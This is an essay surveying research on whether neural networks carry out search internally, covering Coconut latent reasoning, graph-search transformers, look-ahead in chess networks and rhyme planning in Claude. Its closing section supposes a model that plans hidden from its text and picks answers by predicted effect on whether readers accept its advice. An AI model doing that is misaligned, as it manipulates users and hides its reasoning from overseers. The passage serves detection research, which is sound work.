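The best-known claim that search moves inside the model concerns Coconut, a method that feeds a model's hidden states back into it as latent thoughts. Hao and colleagues tested it on ProsQA, a set of logic questions they created. Each question lists statements about invented categories, such as "Every sterpus is a zumpus", and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. The statements form a directed graph with many dead ends.

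To see what a latent thought held, Hao and colleagues interrupted the model after one or two thoughts and had it write the next step. In one problem, the model's probability was split among four categories after the first thought, with "lempus" highest at 0.33. After the second, it gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which can be reached only through one of the other three categories, so the first thought had evidently not fixed the path through "lempus". Across the test set, probability was spread over several candidates after the first thought and more concentrated after the second. The researchers compare this to breadth-first search, which explores all paths to one depth before going deeper.

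Any language model that is unsure of the next word also spreads its probability over several words. This spread counts as search only if the model works out where each option leads and uses that to choose its answer. Hao and colleagues' own comparisons cast doubt on whether the model does this in its latent thoughts. The table gives GPT-2's accuracy on ProsQA in percent.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
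| Answers only | 76.7 |
| Written steps | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 97.0 |
| Coconut's schedule, with fixed pause tokens as thoughts | 96.6 |
| Coconut's schedule, with no thoughts | 95.5 |
| Stepwise internalization | 98.2 |

Almost all of the gain comes from removing the written steps in stages. A model with no latent thoughts does nearly as well as Coconut, so an ordinary forward pass can be enough to solve these problems. The model may be carrying out a search across GPT-2's 12 layers or using a pattern in how the questions were generated.

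Cui and colleagues found a similar result in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* when they removed latent thoughts from trained models. Coconut and CODI kept nearly the same accuracy on ProsQA even with no thoughts left. When the researchers instead added random noise much larger than the thoughts, a Coconut model based on a one-billion-parameter Llama stayed at 99.4%. Of the methods tested, only CoLaR, which trains its latent thoughts to match averages of the written tokens, lost most of its advantage over guessing, falling from 98.2% to 60.9%.

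For comparison, the same noise on the last written token cut an ordinary step-by-step model's score from 90.6% to 0.4%. Guessing between two categories would score 50%, so the noise must have broken the model's output altogether. The drop therefore does not measure how much the model relied on its written steps.

The claim was more likely to hold on the GSM8K word problems, because Coconut does depend on its latent thoughts there. Cui and colleagues let a modified Coconut model reason in latent thoughts for one to five steps, then sampled 100 continuations in text. They compared it with a model that had written the same number of steps. The table gives the average number of different next steps among the 100 samples and two measures of final accuracy, in percent.

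| Steps so far | Next steps, latent | Next steps, written | At least one right, latent | At least one right, written | Majority right, latent | Majority right, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 82 | 62 | 44 | 44 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 3.3 | 79 | 55 | 42 | 44 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 76 | 48 | 40 | 43 |
| 4 | 17.2 | 2.0 | 70 | 46 | 40 | 44 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.3 | 69 | 44 | 39 | 44 |

Latent thoughts leave many more possibilities open. The number of open possibilities soon falls, though, whereas in a breadth-first search it should keep growing. Cui and colleagues conclude that the model does not carry out breadth-first search, because it prunes some possibilities before exploring them enough.

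That conclusion holds for breadth-first search, though many good search methods also prune. The last four columns are stronger evidence against search in general. If the model were comparing alternatives, it should favour the right one, yet the majority answer from latent thoughts was no better than the one from written steps and usually slightly worse. The samples may vary simply because a latent thought specifies the next step less precisely than a written one, and more varied guesses are more likely to include a correct one by luck.

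Theorists have shown that latent thoughts could support a parallel search. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-layer transformer that decides whether one node of a directed graph can be reached from another. Each latent thought blends the vectors for many nodes, so it can represent an entire search frontier. If no shortest path in the graph is longer than D steps, D thoughts are enough. The best known result for a fixed-depth transformer that writes its steps needs on the order of n² steps for a graph with n nodes. On the tree with 64 end points, six thoughts would cover every branch.

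The same researchers report that small networks learn solutions like the one they constructed. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyzes why training produces thoughts that blend the reachable nodes, even though each training example demonstrates only one path and would seem to reward following that path alone. Search can therefore move into latent thoughts, and models can learn to do this in simple settings. The tests on ProsQA and GSM8K give little reason to think that larger Coconut models have learned it.

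### Networks that learned to search a graph

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) provides firmer evidence, using ordinary transformers with no latent thoughts. Each problem lists the connections of a directed graph without cycles and names a start and a goal, and the model has to give the next node on a path between them. New graphs were generated throughout training, so memorizing them would not help.

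The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps a solver must explore before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. In simple random graphs, the lookahead is nearly always one or two. A six-layer network trained on those graphs did badly on larger lookaheads, including some that occurred in its training data. They then built graphs of up to 41 nodes in which lookaheads up to 20 were equally common and simple cues did not reveal the answer. A network trained on these graphs was nearly perfect on every kind of test graph.

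Saparov and colleagues looked for the network's method by altering individual attention weights and input tokens and tracing which transfers of information the answer depended on. The network appears to store, at each node's position, the set of nodes that node can reach. Each layer merges a node's set with the set of another node that it already includes. If node 1 reaches node 3, and node 3 reaches node 5, node 1's set now includes node 5. The distance covered can double with every layer, so three rounds of merging would be enough for the tree of depth six. The network can then choose as its next step the node whose set includes the goal.

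This fits the definition of relocated search. The sets for nodes on wrong branches are the alternatives, and the network compares them by checking which set contains the goal. The direct evidence covers only the correct path. The researchers counted a problem as explained if they found an unbroken series of merges along that path, and they found one in almost all problems for trained networks but not for an untrained one. They infer that the network builds sets for all the other nodes at the same time. This is very likely, because the early layers cannot confine their merging to the correct path before the network has identified it.

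The learned search has limits. A network trained on lookaheads up to 12 also solved 13 and 14, but nothing longer. Its merges often covered less distance than they could have, because it could solve its training problems without making full use of its six layers. With eight layers and a fixed width, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not help at the sizes tested. A network that wrote out its steps as a depth-first search, following one branch to its end before trying the next, needed only three layers but still struggled on larger graphs.

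Networks trained differently can learn other methods. The networks in *Spectral Journey* learned to predict shortest paths by comparing distances between learned vectors for the edges of the graph. This seems closer to amortized search, because the networks use a learned measure of distance instead of exploring where each edge leads. Finding the right path therefore does not show that a network also explored the wrong ones, even on graphs with real forks.

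### Look-ahead in chess networks

The graph networks' problems reward one simple algorithm, while chess can show what networks learn when habits and calculation are both useful. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. The transformer plays strongly without any search outside the network. Training may have amortized Stockfish's planning, as the title suggests, but the network might also look ahead internally.

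Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, can be used to test this. Its policy network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move. In training, a tree search explored each position and the network learned to predict how often the search visited each move, so its training is amortized optimization by design. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network still considers future moves when it runs without the search.

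The network has 15 layers and a separate hidden state for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not. They then replaced the hidden state at one square with the hidden state at the same square in a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, doing this at the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect at any unrelated square averaged 0.55. A probe could also predict the player's second move in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

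The network therefore uses information about its own future moves, even though it was trained to imitate the results of search. But Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle. They call what they found look-ahead and reserve "search" for comparing several lines, which they did not test for.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether a network evaluates alternative lines of play, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. If the network evaluates both lines, damaging its representation of how one continues should push it towards the other. Replacing the hidden state at the landing square of the later move in one line often did raise the odds of the first move in the other. An attention head that carries information from later moves back to earlier ones appeared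 to do so separately for each line.

By the definition used here, this is search moved inside the model, though on a very small scale, with two alternatives and a depth of a few moves. Cruz is more cautious and says the experiments cannot settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns. The network responds to certain patterns of squares several different numbers of moves ahead, which is consistent with either explanation. Information about later moves is also fainter, and the effects reach only to about the seventh move in a line, counting both players.

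Look-ahead does not always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied a version of the logit lens to every layer of the same network. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Patching showed that the network still used the later moves of the winning line in these puzzles, and a probe could decode the next one up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

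Most forgotten puzzles involve sacrificing a piece, and the network usually replaces the sacrifice with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers shift towards safe play. When they pushed the hidden states against this preference, the network recovered 72% of the forgotten puzzles. The tree search used in training would have put 93% of its visits on the winning move, so the training objective does not explain these errors. A preference for safe play probably helps in most positions, but here it overrode a correct calculation. The same network thus contains both amortized habits and relocated look-ahead, and either can determine the move it plays.

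Sandmann and colleagues also mention studies that found planning inside networks trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Training on games seems to produce internal look-ahead fairly reliably. It is much less clear how far language models do the same when they answer without written steps. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing rhyming verse, represents several candidate rhyme words before it starts a line, and that suppressing one of them made the model write towards another. The model therefore represents real alternatives, but choosing a rhyme takes much less look-ahead than solving a problem that requires following each option for several steps.

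### When an answer leaves out planning

The difference matters for a system that people use only to answer questions, such as which of several policies to adopt. If search had moved inside the model, the system would generate and compare options in its hidden states, and its written text would omit this planning. A reader would see the option it chose but not those it rejected or why. If the system had internalized only a computation with one correct next step at each point, the text would omit intermediate steps but no choices between options.

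A model that has amortized search does no planning at run time, so its text has no planning to omit. Its explanation could still mislead by describing deliberation that never happened. The planning that shaped the answer would have happened during training, as with the tree searches used to train Leela. Sandmann and colleagues note that reinforcement learning on written reasoning can have a similar effect, because the model explores many chains of thought and training builds the successful ones into its weights. Inspecting that planning would require examining the training records instead of the running model.

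A system can search internally without having aims of its own. The graph networks, for example, look for whichever node the question names. A learned optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense would be more worrying if its objective concerned what happens after it answers, such as whether the reader accepts the advice. It could then compare possible answers by their predicted consequences and write only the one it ranks highest. To detect this, researchers would have to find a rejected answer in the hidden states and show that changing its predicted consequences changes what the system writes. The forgotten puzzles add a difficulty, because a network can contain a correct plan that doesn't affect its output.
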